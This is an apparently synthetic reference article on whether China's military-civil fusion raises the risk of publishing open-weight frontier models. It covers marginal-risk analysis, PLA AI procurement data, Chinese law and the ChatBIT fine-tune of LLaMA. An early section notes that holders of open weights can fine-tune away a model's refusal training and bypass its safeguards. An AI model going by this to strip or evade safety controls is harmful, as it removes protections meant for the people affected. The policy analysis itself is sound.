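# Does civil-military fusion change the risk of releasing open-weight frontier models?

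## Open weights, fusion policies and how the risk of a release is judged

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose developer has published its weights, the trained numerical values that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with suitable hardware, including an army, can download the weights, run the model and alter it. A closed model stays on its developer's machines, and others can use it only through a service the developer controls. Chinese and American companies both publish open-weight models, and some of these come close to the frontier, the highest general capability of their time.

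Civil-military fusion is any arrangement by which a state draws civilian technology, firms and researchers into military work. The best-known example is China's military-civil fusion policy, which serves the country's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The policy raises the possibility that a model released for programmers worldwide also supplies the PLA, which matters to developers deciding whether to publish a strong model and to governments deciding whether to allow it. Whether a release does supply the PLA depends heavily on what the PLA could run without it.

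### What published weights add to paid access

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, count a model as open if its weights are widely available, even if the developer withholds the code and training data or sets conditions on use. They list five distinctive properties of such models: broader access, easier customisation, local operation, no way to withdraw a model once released, and weak monitoring. Hospitals value local operation because it keeps patient records in the building, and armies have an even stronger motive to keep their data in-house.

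A user of a closed model sends every question to the developer's servers, where the developer can log it and link it to others from the same account. Staff officers who used such a model to plan an operation would be disclosing their plans to a foreign company. If the model's weights are open, the officers can copy them onto a network with no internet connection and use the model without the developer seeing their questions.

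The weights also allow unrestricted fine-tuning, which means further training of an existing model on a smaller, specialised set of data. Some developers of closed models sell fine-tuning as a service, but they choose the methods and handle the data. An army that holds the weights can train the model on classified manuals as often as it likes. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, but whoever holds the weights can use fine-tuning to remove that behaviour, so the supplier loses any say over how the model is used. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testing body, judged GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, potentially harder to trick with clever prompts than other Chinese open models. It added that anyone who hosts such a model can get round its safeguards anyway (CAISI, 2026).

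A developer can close a customer's account, but it cannot revoke copies of a model that people have already downloaded, and those people can pass them on. A licence may forbid military use, but Kapoor and colleagues note that such terms are hard to enforce and easy for a malicious user to ignore. The developer therefore loses control of published weights much as it would if they were stolen. Mahmood (2026), in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, pointed out that a thief can deploy or fine-tune stolen weights at once. Publication lets the same people do this without having to steal the weights.

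Practical barriers to running open-weight models remain. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Even in a compressed format that uses half a byte per weight, the weights alone would fill about 1.4 terabytes of memory. Running the model therefore requires data-centre hardware and people with the skills to operate it.

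### From Deng's integration to Xi's "integrated" system

China's policy originally moved resources from the arms industry to civilian production. From 1978 Deng Xiaoping promoted civil-military integration (*junmin jiehe*), under which arms factories with idle capacity made civilian goods such as motorcycles and refrigerators, and the civilian business helped support the military one. Hu Jintao announced "military-civil fusion" (*junmin ronghe*) at the Communist Party's congress in 2007. By then civilian industry led in much of electronics and software, and the leadership wanted that technology to reach the armed forces.

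Xi Jinping made military-civil fusion a national strategy in 2015 and in 2017 set up a central commission, which he chaired, to direct it. The 2017 party congress also called for an "integrated national strategic system and capabilities", a broader idea that joins civilian and military planning across science, industry, infrastructure and mobilisation. Beijing now uses the term military-civil fusion less in public because Washington has based sanctions and visa rules on it. The aim remains, and the 2022 congress called for the integrated system to be strengthened. Other states have their own arrangements, such as the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which has brought commercial technology into the US armed forces since 2015.

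The effect of China's fusion policy is less certain than its goal. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes that goal as an army that matches and eventually surpasses American capabilities by working more closely with civilian firms. Its study of PLA contract notices found that private companies play a substantial role and may be speeding the spread of AI through the armed forces, but CSET could not tell whether the fusion strategy was the reason. For judging a release, the reason matters less than the purchases themselves. An army that can buy from civilian integrators, companies that build finished systems around someone else's model, can use a published model sooner than an army that cannot.

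### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do without it. For example, a model that repeats facts about a pathogen from an encyclopaedia adds little risk by doing so. Kapoor and colleagues introduced the concept to the debate on open models because earlier studies often showed that a model could help with something dangerous but did not test whether a web search or a closed model would help as much.

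Kapoor and colleagues' method has six steps. The analyst identifies the threat, including the attacker and their resources; describes the risk that exists without open models; describes the defences that exist without them; looks for evidence of the risk that open models add; asks how easily defenders could respond; and states the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against this list and found six incomplete. They also analysed two cases themselves. They found a low marginal risk for automated searches for software flaws, since attackers had long used other tools for this. They found a considerable marginal risk for non-consensual sexual images, because fine-tuning had let amateurs produce pictures of specific people. The judgement on software flaws is weak evidence about hacking now, because it dates from early 2024 and was based on much weaker models.

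An army is unusual among attackers because it has money, engineers and often a domestic AI industry. Its risk is already high without the release, so the baseline has to be chosen carefully. The natural baseline is the best alternative model, meaning the most capable model a given military could run privately if the release had not happened. This could be a domestic open-weight model, or a closed domestic model whose maker would install it on a military network. Paid access to a closed foreign model does not count, because the supplier can monitor use and refuse service.

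Kapoor and colleagues state that their framework is not a complete rule for release decisions. It does not weigh harms against the benefits of openness, and it cannot cover risks nobody has thought of yet. It also does not specify how an analyst should quantify the steps.

### A working formula

To compare cases, this reference uses a working formula of its own:

military gain from a release ≈ (released model's capability − best alternative model's capability) × absorption × time until the alternative catches up

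Capability can be a score on any common scale. Absorption is how far a military can turn an available model into systems its units use. Here it runs from 0, where nothing leaves the laboratory, to 1, where units use everything the model can do. Time is in months, so the result is in "point-months", a unit that has meaning only within the comparison. If the alternative is already as good as the released model, the gain is zero.

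The lead and the time are linked. Suppose the best alternative improves by a steady *r* points a month. It then needs (lead ÷ *r*) months to catch up, and the formula becomes:

gain ≈ absorption × lead² ÷ *r*

Doubling the lead therefore quadruples the gain. Strictly, the total is half as large because the lead shrinks over those months, but this is true of every release, so comparisons between releases don't change. A release matters a great deal when it is far above the best alternative and very little when it is only slightly above it.

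Fusion has two opposing effects in this formula. It raises absorption, because civilian engineers and integrators help the army put models to use. It also raises the best alternative, because an army with close ties to domestic laboratories can already use their models, so a foreign release adds less. If fusion doubles absorption, the two effects cancel when the lead falls by about 29 per cent, for instance from 12 points to 8.5. If the lead falls further, fusion reduces the foreign release's value to the army.

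In China, fusion probably has a stronger effect on absorption at present than on the PLA's best alternative. That alternative is strong largely because Chinese companies publish their models, which the PLA can download without any special policy. Fusion can add access to models that Chinese companies keep closed. In data running to December 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave Alibaba's closed Qwen3-Max a score of 145.28 on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and gave Alibaba's best open model 145.26. The estimate for Qwen3-Max has a wide margin of error, but on these figures private access to it would have given the PLA almost no advantage. Such access would matter more if Chinese companies began to hold back their best models.

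### Two American releases compared

Epoch AI estimated from the same data that Chinese models had trailed the US frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model from November 2025, scored 153.99, while the best Chinese open model, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking, scored 145.26. If Google had published the weights, the PLA would have had an 8.7-point improvement for about seven months, based on the average lag. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model released in August 2025, scored 139.64, lower than a Chinese model that was already available for download.

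The result changes with a later pair of scores. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, gives Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5 a score of 163 and Kimi K3 a score of 158. Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace a five-point lead lasts a little over four months. The table sets absorption at 0.5 throughout for illustration only.

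| Release | Score | Best Chinese open model | Lead | Months to catch up | Gain (point-months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, if Google had published it in late 2025 | 154.0 | 145.3 | 8.7 | 7 | about 31 |
| gpt-oss-120b, published in August 2025 | 139.6 | 145.3 | none | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5, if Anthropic had published it in mid-2026 | 163 | 158 | 5 | 4.3 | about 11 |

The zero does not depend on the guess about absorption, because the PLA gains no capability from a model worse than what it has, however skilled it is at using models. The other two figures are uncertain. At the outer edges of Epoch's error ranges, the lead of Gemini 3 Pro over the Qwen model could be anything from 3 to 17 points. Absorption is even less certain, because nobody has published a measurement of it. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), a Chinese digest of a report by the Center for a New American Security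 in Washington, gives a rough indication. It reports that leading Chinese models could already support intelligence analysis and operational planning, but that power consumption and slow responses had kept the military from deploying them widely.

The PLA's gain from a release also depends on timing, because it grows with the square of the American lead over China. SCSP's approximate readings of Epoch's index put that lead at 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, and 9 in November 2025. Publishing the best American model in November 2025 would therefore have given the PLA about nine times the gain of doing so in January.

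### How large the gap is now

The most carefully documented newer estimate is close to Epoch's. In May, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, was about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI used a method from the statistics of school examinations, which gives each model *i* a capability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The model's chance of solving the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is an S-shaped curve that is one half when capability equals difficulty. CAISI fitted these values to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks and compared the American and Chinese trends over time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 on the resulting scale and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, which gives GPT-5.5 about twelve times the odds of solving a given task.

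DeepSeek's own figures had put V4 level with American models only two months old. Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, V4 scored 90 per cent against 96 for GPT-5.5. On an unpublished programming test that CAISI built, it scored 44 against 78. Developers can tune a model towards public benchmarks, deliberately or not, so the unpublished test is a more trustworthy guide to how a model would perform on unfamiliar military work.

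By the summer the gap looked narrower. CAISI's July assessment matched GLM-5.2, released in June, with an American model from December 2025, a lag of about six months by release date. In hacking, it matched an American model from February, a lag of about four months. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) then reported that Kimi K3 had beaten the leading American models in a test of front-end coding, after years in which American policymakers took comfort from estimates of a lead of six to 12 months. According to Flanders-China, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, another Washington think tank, wrote that China had caught up. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, thought the model was at least four months behind overall and guessed six. The more cautious view has held up better. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*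 (2026) found the model well short of the leading American models in hacking, and ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) noted that it had slipped from third place to ninth in one general ranking by September. In late November, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) warned of a lag of up to nine months.

Seven months therefore remains a reasonable central estimate of the lag, within a range of roughly four to nine. A separate figure that often appears alongside it compares the best open-weight models of any nationality with the best closed ones. Epoch AI found that the open models had trailed by an average of four months, or 8 index points, since January 2026. That implies the frontier is advancing by 24 points a year, well above the longer trend of 14. If so, each month of lag represents more capability than it used to, and a gap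 that shrinks in months may not have shrunk in points.

The catch-up time also depends partly on American companies. Chinese laboratories have far less computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as two prominent Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and, above all, distillation (training one model on another's outputs). If American companies shut off what China derives from the United States, the PLA's best alternative would improve more slowly, and a frontier model that an American company then released with open weights would keep its lead for longer.

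## PLA contract records: who supplies military AI in China

In China, contractors often turn models into systems that military units can use, and the PLA publishes many of its unclassified requests and contract awards online. CSET has used these records in two studies, one on which organisations win AI contracts and the other on what the PLA asks for. The studies provide unusually detailed public evidence of how the PLA absorbs AI, but they cover only 2023 and 2024, so they end just before DeepSeek released R1.

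### From request to award

A private company needs permits and certifications before it can bid for sensitive work. CSET's *Opinions on Measures to Accelerate the Absorption of Leading Private Enterprises* (2014), a translation of a Chinese guide, explains that the requirements depend on how classified and sensitive the contract is. Evron's *China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021) reports that a supplier's licence can take half a year to obtain, and probably takes much longer.

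PLA units publish requests for products on the PLA's procurement website, which opened to competitive bidding in 2015. China Daily (2015) reported that more than 20 bidders competed in the first tender to supply about 90 million yuan ($14.5 million) worth of goods such as protective masks and lighting, and that both military and civilian bidders won. Zhou reported in the South China Morning Post that the PLA invited private companies into research projects worth an estimated 6 billion yuan in 2017.

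A request sets out what the unit wants, a target price and other conditions. In the system Evron describes, bidders send proposals directly to the department that will use the product. Outside agencies also handle some tenders, and the South China Morning Post reported in *China’s military disqualifies procurement company for ‘serious risks’ of leaked secrets* that the PLA disqualified one agency for keeping confidential documents on unprotected computers. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China’s Military AI Wish List*, found that many requests for AI work require a finished product within three to six months of signing. Many also accept only companies that have operated for at least three years.

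After choosing a supplier, the buyer publishes an award notice that names the product and the winner. Most notices also list up to three bidders, and about three-quarters give the price. In January 2024, for example, Northwestern Polytechnical University won close to $167,000 to develop a "multimodal human-machine integrated intelligent decision control system". Other notices are much vaguer about the product. In November 2023, the same university won almost $700,000 to design and verify "a certain model algorithm".

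The PLA can punish bidders who cheat. *The Private Firms Powering China’s Military AI Push* (2026) describes how the PLA barred Shanxi 100 Trust, a private computing company with 266 staff, from military procurement for a year over falsified bid documents. A company that performs well may receive follow-on work by invitation or without competition, and the PLA does not publish all of those contracts.

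### What CSET counted

McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, collected 2,857 AI-related award notices from January 2023 to December 2024. They searched a larger set of documents for Chinese keywords and classified each candidate twice, once by the words in its title and once with OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini model. When the two results differed, a person decided. They counted as AI-related anything that may involve building or using AI, including drones, specialised chips and data labelling, but excluded medical systems.

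The title words that counted towards AI include "software", "server" and "data", so some of the notices may describe fairly ordinary computing. McFaul and colleagues give no separate count for language models, the part of the total most directly relevant to open-weight releases.

Of the 3,789 organisations that bid, 1,560 won at least one contract. CSET examined the 338 that had won two or more, after crediting subsidiaries' contracts to their parent organisations. It did not classify the other 1,222 winners, which account for roughly 43 per cent of the notices.

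The 2,090 notices that gave a value add up to $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. The total is less than a thousandth of China's military spending over the two years. The notices exclude classified contracts, so the PLA almost certainly spends more on AI than this, but outsiders can't tell how much more. CSET counted 1,039 public notices between May and December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, a rise of 20 per cent.

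### Private suppliers win more contracts, state firms more money

McFaul and colleagues sorted the 338 regular suppliers into state-owned enterprises, research institutions (mostly universities) and "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that declare no state ownership. The vendors make up 72 per cent of the suppliers and won the most contracts, but the state-owned enterprises' contracts were worth over four times as much on average.

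| Type of supplier | Organisations | Contracts | Total published value | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | about 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

The number of contracts for state firms is an estimate from CSET's other figures. Dividing these firms' $242.9 million by their average contract value of $747,340 gives 325 contracts with a published price, and 21 per cent of their contracts had no published price. On these figures, the nontraditional vendors won 48 per cent of the group's contracts but only 26 per cent of the money.

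State firms and institutes with long-standing military ties also took 11 of the top 15 places. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its institutes won 92 contracts, and China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned maker of military electronics, won 90. The only nontraditional vendor to win at least 20 contracts was iFlytek Digital, whose contracts include a speech translation system and a decision-support system. CSET counts subsidiaries' contracts as the parent group's, which partly explains why state groups with dozens of subsidiaries rank so high. It is a weaker explanation for their lead in contract value.

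Two-thirds of the vendors were founded after 2010, and 208 of the 243 have less than $10 million in registered capital, the sum that owners have committed to invest. Registered capital is an imperfect guide to size, but a company with so little could hardly train a frontier model. To sell the PLA a system built on a strong language model, it has to start from someone else's, which makes it an integrator. A deadline of three to six months also leaves little time to train a large model from scratch.

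A company with no declared state ownership can still have state ties. Sichuan Tengden, which CSET counts as a nontraditional vendor, sold the PLA Rocket Force a combat drone that has flown around Japan and Taiwan. Its founder came from a state aircraft design institute, and two provincial-level governments invested heavily in it. iFlytek Digital's former parent, iFlytek, reportedly sold its stake in 2021, but the new owners included iFlytek executives. CSET accepts that many of its nontraditional vendors almost certainly have indirect or hidden state ties, so its 72 per cent figure is better read as an upper limit on the share of private companies in the group.

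Civilian universities also won contracts. Tsinghua University won seven, including one for software that generates virtual targets for drones. East China Normal University, which the Australian Strategic Policy Institute rates as a low security risk, won five. Most of the vendors and research institutions in the data are not under US sanctions. Blacklisting the traditional arms makers therefore leaves the PLA with many other suppliers that can still buy foreign technology.

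The evidence that these suppliers compete on equal terms is weaker. Nontraditional vendors won 61 per cent of the contracts for which they appear as bidders, against 63 per cent for state firms. But the notices list at most the three most competitive bids, so they omit any bid that finished fourth or lower. The dataset also includes sole-source awards, which involve no competition.

### What the PLA asks for

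Probasco and colleagues examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the same two years, concentrating on command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence, surveillance and targeting. They found no requests for major weapons systems. Most budgets were small, which suggests that the PLA was paying for prototypes and expected some to fail.

Many of the requests are for work that a general language model could do or support. One unit wanted software to read news and social media, predict how events would develop and help commanders plan a response. Such decision support particularly appeals to the PLA, whose leaders doubt their own officers' judgement. Other requests were for rapid translation of Ukrainian and English documents, or for automatic weekly and monthly reports on collected material. A psychological warfare request called for a language model to gather information online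 about the people the PLA hoped to influence. Another described a library of fake video, audio, images and text built from sources in at least ten languages.

Other requests depend more on specialised models trained on sensor data. The PLA wanted to identify submarines from sonar recordings, track ships by combining several kinds of sensor, and work out the orbits and orientation of satellites. It also wanted facial recognition for its bases and a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. A better open-weight language model would add little to a sonar classifier, though it might help the engineers who write the code. Cyber requests, such as tools to find hidden backdoors or trace an intruder, fall in between, because strong general models are now good at programming.

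Probasco and colleagues did not count requests by technique or task, because many were too vague or involved several at once. Their study therefore doesn't show what share of the PLA's demand a language model could meet. They report that some requests named DeepSeek's models and that others were for chips designed by the American companies Nvidia and AMD.

A request also shows only what a unit hoped to buy. Probasco and colleagues could not establish which proposals worked or which systems the PLA adopted. The difference between 9,000 requests and 2,857 awards is not a failure rate, because the requests include early notices of intent and one purchase can produce several documents. Other researchers will struggle to check the findings, since the requests are no longer online and CSET withheld references to individual documents. The requests are evidence that the PLA wants to absorb AI across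 many kinds of work, but they do not give a value for absorption in the working formula.

### Why companies bid

Nontraditional vendors' contracts average about $170,000, so these companies must expect to gain more than the first payment when they bid. McFaul and colleagues write that a successful public contract can lead to work that outsiders cannot compete for, and that military work can bring higher margins than the crowded civilian market. Registered suppliers also qualify for government subsidies and gain a reputation as trusted companies. This account is plausible, but it rests largely on one blog post on the Chinese portal Sohu.

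Evron documents the subsidies better. Sichuan province promised local companies 2 per cent of their research spending on fusion products, up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million). A national contest for dual-use (civilian and military) projects paid winners between 1 million and 3 million yuan. By mid-2019 China had 32 industrial bases that offered favourable terms to companies doing military-related development.

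Civilian companies also have strong reasons to avoid military work. They have little bargaining power over contract terms, and many fear that defence firms will take their intellectual property. Writing for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai add in *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021) that commercial work is often more lucrative. For a company with customers abroad, such as Alibaba, visible military work can also be a liability. Military work therefore suits a small domestic integrator much better than a large developer with an international business.

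### What Chinese law can compel

American officials have often claimed that Chinese companies must share technology with the military. In January 2020 Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, said that Chinese law obliged both companies and researchers to do so. The law people cite most often is the National Intelligence Law of 2017. Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, explains that Article 7 obliges organisations and citizens to assist state intelligence work and that Article 14 lets intelligence agencies demand this help. Article 17 lets officials commandeer communications equipment, vehicles and buildings. Du and Yu (2020), summarising the law as amended in 2018, include military intelligence agencies among the bodies that can require assistance.

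Tanner reads the law as imposing a strong obligation to help the state. The law does not define "intelligence work", and nothing in it expressly allows anyone to refuse. It punishes people who "obstruct" intelligence activities but does not specify whether failing to cooperate counts as obstruction. The drafters removed "enterprises" from the list of those who must help, but they kept "organizations", and officials can still approach employees as individual citizens. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC, 2023) similarly warned that China's security laws could force Chinese employees of American companies to assist the state.

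Kania and Laskai found no law that makes participation in military-civil fusion compulsory. The National Defence Law of 1997 and the National Security Law of 2015 impose general duties to contribute to defence and security, but neither sets up a procedure for transferring technology to the PLA. Legislators had been discussing a dedicated fusion law since 2012 but had not passed one when Kania and Laskai wrote. However, DigiChina's *Five Important Takeaways From China's Draft Data Security Law* notes that the draft law required companies to cooperate with officials' requests for data, though officials first had to go through "strict approval procedures".

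The disagreement is partly about what the state would do in practice. Kania and Laskai accept that Beijing can force a company to hand over a particular technology, with or without a law, but they doubt that it does so routinely and point to companies that have resisted. When a regulator demanded user data from the ride-hailing company Didi, Didi was reluctant at first and then supplied it on paper, which made it harder to use. CNAS also observes that coercion might secure a single invention but is a poor way to get years of engineering work from thousands of suppliers.

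Both readings can be right. The National Intelligence Law gives Beijing strong legal power to obtain a specific file, such as the weights of a closed Chinese model. It is much less useful for making a company adapt that model to a military network and maintain it. If Chinese developers stopped publishing their strongest work, legal compulsion could therefore give the PLA a better alternative model than it would otherwise have, but it would do less to help the PLA absorb that model.

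### How well fusion works

Kania and Laskai called fusion "primarily aspirational" in 2021. State-owned arms makers still dominated the defence sector, and few private companies had entered it. Chinese experts estimated in 2019 that only 2 per cent of private high-tech companies did defence work, mostly in auxiliary roles, up from less than 1 per cent in 2010. Companies with foreign investors, including investors from Hong Kong and Macau, could not obtain the necessary licences. State and commercial backers had announced fusion funds worth more than $68.5 billion, but some of that money may never have existed, and some may have gone back to state arms makers.

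Evron is just as critical, noting that only about 2,000 civilian enterprises held licences to supply the defence system by early 2019. He cites a Chinese newspaper analysis that accused the organisations involved of blocking fusion laws to protect their own interests. He thinks the policy had helped military research, where universities and companies brought in new expertise, much more than production or maintenance. A later analysis in War on the Rocks also contrasts visible gains in research, including AI for command systems, with unresolved problems in procurement.

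The evidence for these criticisms predates the period CSET studied, and Kania's own emphasis has since changed. In testimony to a US congressional commission, Kania (2023) described a new group of technology companies around the traditional arms makers, and said some companies in this group had made fusion central to their business. CSET's numbers fit that description. They are also compatible with the old estimate of 2 per cent, because a few hundred companies can win nearly half of the regular suppliers' AI contracts while almost all of China's technology sector does no defence work.

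CSET leaves open whether the policy produced this pattern. Of the nontraditional vendors, 73 were founded between 2015 and 2017, when Xi made fusion a national strategy, but China's civilian technology industry was also growing quickly then, and many of the companies might have appeared anyway. Testing this would require comparable contract records from before the reforms, which CSET does not have. Private companies may also play a smaller role than the public notices suggest. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA publishes such specific requests partly to attract suppliers from outside the traditional defence industry, while the classified work probably goes more often to organisations it already trusts.

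Many of the obstacles that the sceptics describe matter less for open-weight models than for other technology. A developer that is too new to meet the three-year rule, or that has foreign investors, may be unable to bid for a contract. But if it publishes its weights, a licensed integrator can download the model and bid with a system built on it, without the developer's involvement or knowledge. Fears about intellectual property do not stop the transfer either, because the developer has already given the model away. The integrator still faces the difficulty of getting a licence, winning the contract and delivering something that soldiers will use.

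## ChatBIT: Chinese military researchers fine-tune Meta's Llama

*Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, a Reuters report (Pomfret and Pang, 2024), revealed that a Chinese team had turned Meta's Llama into a military question-answering tool called ChatBIT. This was the first well-documented case of PLA researchers adapting a foreign open model, and politicians in Washington cited it as a reason to control open-weight releases. It supports such controls less than the headlines suggested, because Chinese companies had already published better models than the one the team chose.

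### Who built ChatBIT, and how

*Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) described ChatBIT in a journal of the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. Two of the six authors worked at separate institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body. Three, including the lead author, were at the Beijing Institute of Technology, a university with long-standing defence ties, and one was at Minzu University. The journal lists four institutions, although Reuters counted three. The Beijing Natural Science Foundation, a civilian funder, supported the work with a grant, so ChatBIT is also a small example of civil-military fusion.

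The team wanted help with open-source intelligence, the analysis of public material such as news reports. Zhang and colleagues thought existing language models were unsuitable because they often stated false things as fact. To make ChatBIT, they fine-tuned a Llama model with 13 billion weights on about 100,000 military dialogue records they had collected online. They hoped to extend it later to strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions.

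Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, cites the ChatBIT paper on a cheap method of fine-tuning called low-rank adaptation. It leaves each large table of weights *W* unchanged and adds a correction, the product of two much smaller tables *B* and *A*:

*W′* = *W* + *BA*

If *W* has *d* rows and *d* columns, full fine-tuning adjusts *d*² numbers, while low-rank adaptation adjusts only 2*dr*, where *r* is a small number the researchers choose. In a 13-billion-weight Llama model, *d* is 5,120, so with *r* set to 8 the researchers would train about 82,000 numbers for each such table instead of 26 million.

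Zhang and colleagues' abstract gives no costs, but LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) describes a similar project in which a group of mostly American university researchers fine-tuned the same Llama model into a chatbot, Vicuna-13B, for about $300. They used eight graphics processors for a day, or 192 processor-hours. Meta had used 135,000 processor-hours to train the original model, about 700 times as many. ChatBIT's makers got the result of this expensive first stage from Meta.

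Joelle Pineau, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, told Reuters that 100,000 records were "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens (words or parts of words) used to train most models. This comparison is misleading because fine-tuning needs far less data than initial training. Vicuna's makers fine-tuned it on only about 70,000 conversations. Pineau also questioned what the team had achieved, which is a more serious doubt.

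### The scores and the "90 per cent" figure

Zhang and colleagues compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B on military questions, using four automatic measures of how closely an answer matches a reference answer. BLEU measures how many of the answer's words and short phrases also occur in the reference. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 measure how many of the reference's single words and word pairs occur in the answer, and ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both. ChatBIT scored 2.4 points higher on BLEU and 3.2, 2.3 and 1.6 points higher on the three ROUGE measures.

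None of these measures tests whether an answer is true. An answer that repeats the reference but gets a missile's range wrong would score almost as well as a correct one. Fine-tuning on military dialogue could also raise the scores by teaching the model to phrase answers as expected. The abstract's conclusion that ChatBIT is more accurate and reliable goes well beyond what word overlap can establish. The abstract also gives only the differences between the models' scores, so a reader cannot tell whether either model did well.

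Cheung adds two examples from the paper. Asked about the US Army Research Laboratory, ChatBIT correctly described its work on AI, cybersecurity and drones, while Vicuna answered incorrectly. ChatBIT also explained a Chinese method of evaluating weapons in more depth. The team chose both examples, and two are too few to show how often ChatBIT would mislead an analyst.

Reuters reported that ChatBIT had outperformed models "roughly 90% as capable" as OpenAI's GPT-4. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese researchers build military AI using Meta's open-source Llama model* applied the 90 per cent to ChatBIT itself. Cheung's account suggests that the figure probably came from LMSYS's announcement of Vicuna in March 2023. LMSYS had compared Vicuna with ChatGPT and Google's Bard, using GPT-4 only as the judge. GPT-4 scored each answer to 80 questions out of ten, and Vicuna's total of 638 was 92 per cent of ChatGPT's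 693. LMSYS called this a "fun and non-scientific evaluation".

LMSYS's later tests put Vicuna much further behind GPT-4. In *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023), Vicuna-13B scored 6.39 out of ten on a harder set of questions, against 8.99 for GPT-4. Ratings from users' votes implied that people would prefer GPT-4's answer to Vicuna's about 72 per cent of the time. ChatBIT's small lead over Vicuna in word overlap cannot be converted into a percentage of GPT-4's ability.

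### Which version of Llama

Reports disagree about which Llama model the team used. Pomfret and Pang named Llama 2 13B and dated its release to February 2023, but Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* (2023) dates the release to 18 July. Dawn's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024), another version of the Reuters story, named the same model but omitted the date. RSIS's *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025), a commentary from a Singapore research school, also named Llama 2.

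The abstract names "LLaMA-13B", Meta's spelling for the first version, which makes it fairly clear that ChatBIT used the original LLaMA. Cheung links the model to Llama 2 but describes the earlier one, which Meta introduced in February 2023 after training it on one trillion tokens. *Baichuan 2* (2023), a Chinese developer's technical paper, gives the same figure for the first LLaMA and two trillion for Llama 2. Vicuna also used the original LLaMA, so comparing it with ChatBIT mainly tests the fine-tuning.

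The version of LLaMA used also affects what the case shows about open release. Meta at first granted access only "on a case-by-case basis" to researchers and organisations (quoted by the law firm Ballard Spahr, 2023), but unauthorised copies soon spread online. Zhang and colleagues do not say in their abstract where they got their copy, so ChatBIT may show what happens after a leak, with much the same result as open publication.

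### Jamming, simulation and policing

Cheung and Reuters found several other Chinese papers on military or police uses of Llama. The most specific came from researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), a state-owned aircraft maker, who used Llama 2 to help train software for jamming enemy radar. Llama chose the overall settings, and a separate program that learned by trial and error adjusted the jamming as the enemy manoeuvred. In one simulation, this raised the program's reward score by about 25 to 31 per cent. Researchers define the reward in such simulations, so the figure does not show how well the method would work against a real radar.

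Researchers at NORINCO, a state-owned arms maker, explored using Llama 2 to control simulated troops in training exercises. Police researchers studied Llama-based tools for summarising incidents and classifying reports, with work under way in Yueqing, Zhejiang province. Cheung calls the policing and jamming models "deployed" in a section heading, but the text describes studies and a simulation. Recorded Future (2025), a security company that reviewed PLA papers, patents and procurement records, similarly treats such sources as signs of what people are exploring, not necessarily of official policy.

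### Why Meta's licence could not stop them

All the military uses broke Meta's terms. The *LLaMA License Agreement* for the original model allowed only non-commercial research and prohibited use for "military purposes" or surveillance. Terms for later versions, including those for Llama 4, banned "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any PLA use was unauthorised.

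Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt that a developer could enforce such terms even against an ordinary American user. LLaMA's licence grants rights under "Meta's copyright interests". A copyright licence permits something the owner could otherwise forbid, so if Meta has no copyright in the weights, it has little to license. US copyright requires a human author, but an automated training process produces the weights. Courts may also regard weights as purely functional, which would leave them unprotected even if a human had written them.

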